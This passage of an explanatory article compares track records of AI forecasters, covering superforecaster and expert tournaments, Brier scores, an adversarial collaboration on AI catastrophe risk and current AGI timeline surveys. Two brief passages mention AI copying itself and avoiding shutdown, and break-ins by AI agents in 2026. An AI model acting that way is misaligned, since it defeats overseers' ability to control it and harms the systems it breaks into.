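Luu disclosed having no special financial interest in AI and had earlier criticized people who predicted too much progress. One of them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is widely credited with 86 percent accuracy, but Luu regraded the same predictions and found 7 percent. Self-grading therefore seems to inflate optimists' scores at least as much as skeptics'. Luu also expected the Zitron review to contain mistakes, and later corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction was probably about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5.

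Zitron's errors are weak evidence about how well Marcus or LeCun forecast. All three doubt language models, but Marcus granted that AI would improve a great deal, and LeCun expected human-level systems. Their forecasts should be judged separately from Zitron's, just as Bengio's should be judged separately from Musk's.

A list of bold forecasts about fast progress looks just as bad. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September, five of its eleven predictions had been settled, and only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had come true. The four misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code.

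One success out of five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 4 to 62 percent. More importantly, widely noticed predictions get noticed because they are extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail. Results from studies in which the questions were chosen beforehand and everyone had to answer them indicate that people expect too little of AI, whereas the ledger alone would suggest that they expect too much.

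### Forecasts with real probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting study from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the study brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on the main threats to humanity. The 169 participants gave numerical answers to up to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so nobody had to interpret words like "likely" later.

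The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions resolved by September 2025. Four of them were about AI. Three of those covered benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and the fourth was about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad.

| Outcome that happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
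|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each row as a single yes-or-no event gives the experts an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, both of which are poor. The superforecasters were generally less worried about AI than the experts, so the more worried group did better on these four questions.

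That advantage disappeared when the institute counted all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out luck.

On the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, the experts even more than the superforecasters. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected technology in general to move faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on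 these questions.

Most individuals in both groups also scored worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. A skeptic can therefore score well by doubting everything, provided the questions cover enough subjects, but this habit hurt scores most on the AI questions.

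The institute then checked whether the most accurate forecasters held a particular view of long-term danger. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence available on whether worry is associated with good forecasting, but it comes from only 38 questions, and only a small share of those were about AI.

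There is also weak evidence for the opposite view. The writer Scott Alexander singled out four forecasters or groups that did well in his 2023 contest, and three of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe above the average superforecaster's estimate. But the sample is tiny, the pattern was noticed only afterwards, and the three may share views for reasons unrelated to skill.

### What the two camps disagree about

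A scorecard of AI abilities may also be testing the wrong disagreement. In April and May 2023, while Marcus was preparing to testify, the institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not to spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, so they were not a random sample of people concerned about AI.

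| Median forecast at the end of the project | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. Both camps expected it this century and gave almost the same probability, but their estimates of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. Comparing who best predicted benchmark scores can't settle their disagreement about catastrophe.

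Both groups read each other's arguments and could summarize them well, yet their estimates barely moved. The skeptics started at 0.10 percent and the concerned group at 25 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to that question was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

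Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not test the forecasts any faster. If the risk is constant over time, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 implies only about a 2 percent chance by 2030. Seven years without a catastrophe would therefore favor the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of 1.02 to 1.

The skeptics in the study said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although the agents were pursuing tasks that people had set. Nobody has reported asking the 22 participants whether the break-ins changed their views. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

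The project described the concerned group as more willing to trust long theoretical arguments. One reader reasonably objected that this difference may come from the position each side had to defend, since people who expect a break with the past need an argument for it, while people who expect more of the same can point to history. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future still have a bad record, and that they had failed to persuade people chosen for their accuracy.

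### What forecasters expect now

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's current project, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

Panelists forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to both medians with more than seven months of the year left.

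The superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did in 2022, but they have also revised their views more. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, their average rose by 0.39 in nine months, against 0.20 for the experts. They now expect AI to reach 80 percent success on eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

On AGI, the panel is closer to Marcus than the heads of AI companies are. Its strict definition requires a system to outperform a very good professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, and superforecasters expected it by 2047.

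The headline year of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Experts gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 40 and 60 percent, so the year with an even chance is about 2057. Marcus's 2073 is some 16 years later, and LeCun's range of 2033 to 2043 is earlier. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which may well have moved its estimates earlier.

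Wording can cause errors even in professional surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question asks panelists to predict what other panelists will conclude, which is not quite the same as asking when AGI will exist. Readers noticed that the institute had misreported another question of this kind, and it corrected both its report and the launch post, according to a note under *Introducing LEAP*.

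The panel's advantage over testimony is that the same people give numerical forecasts on many questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 1 percent.
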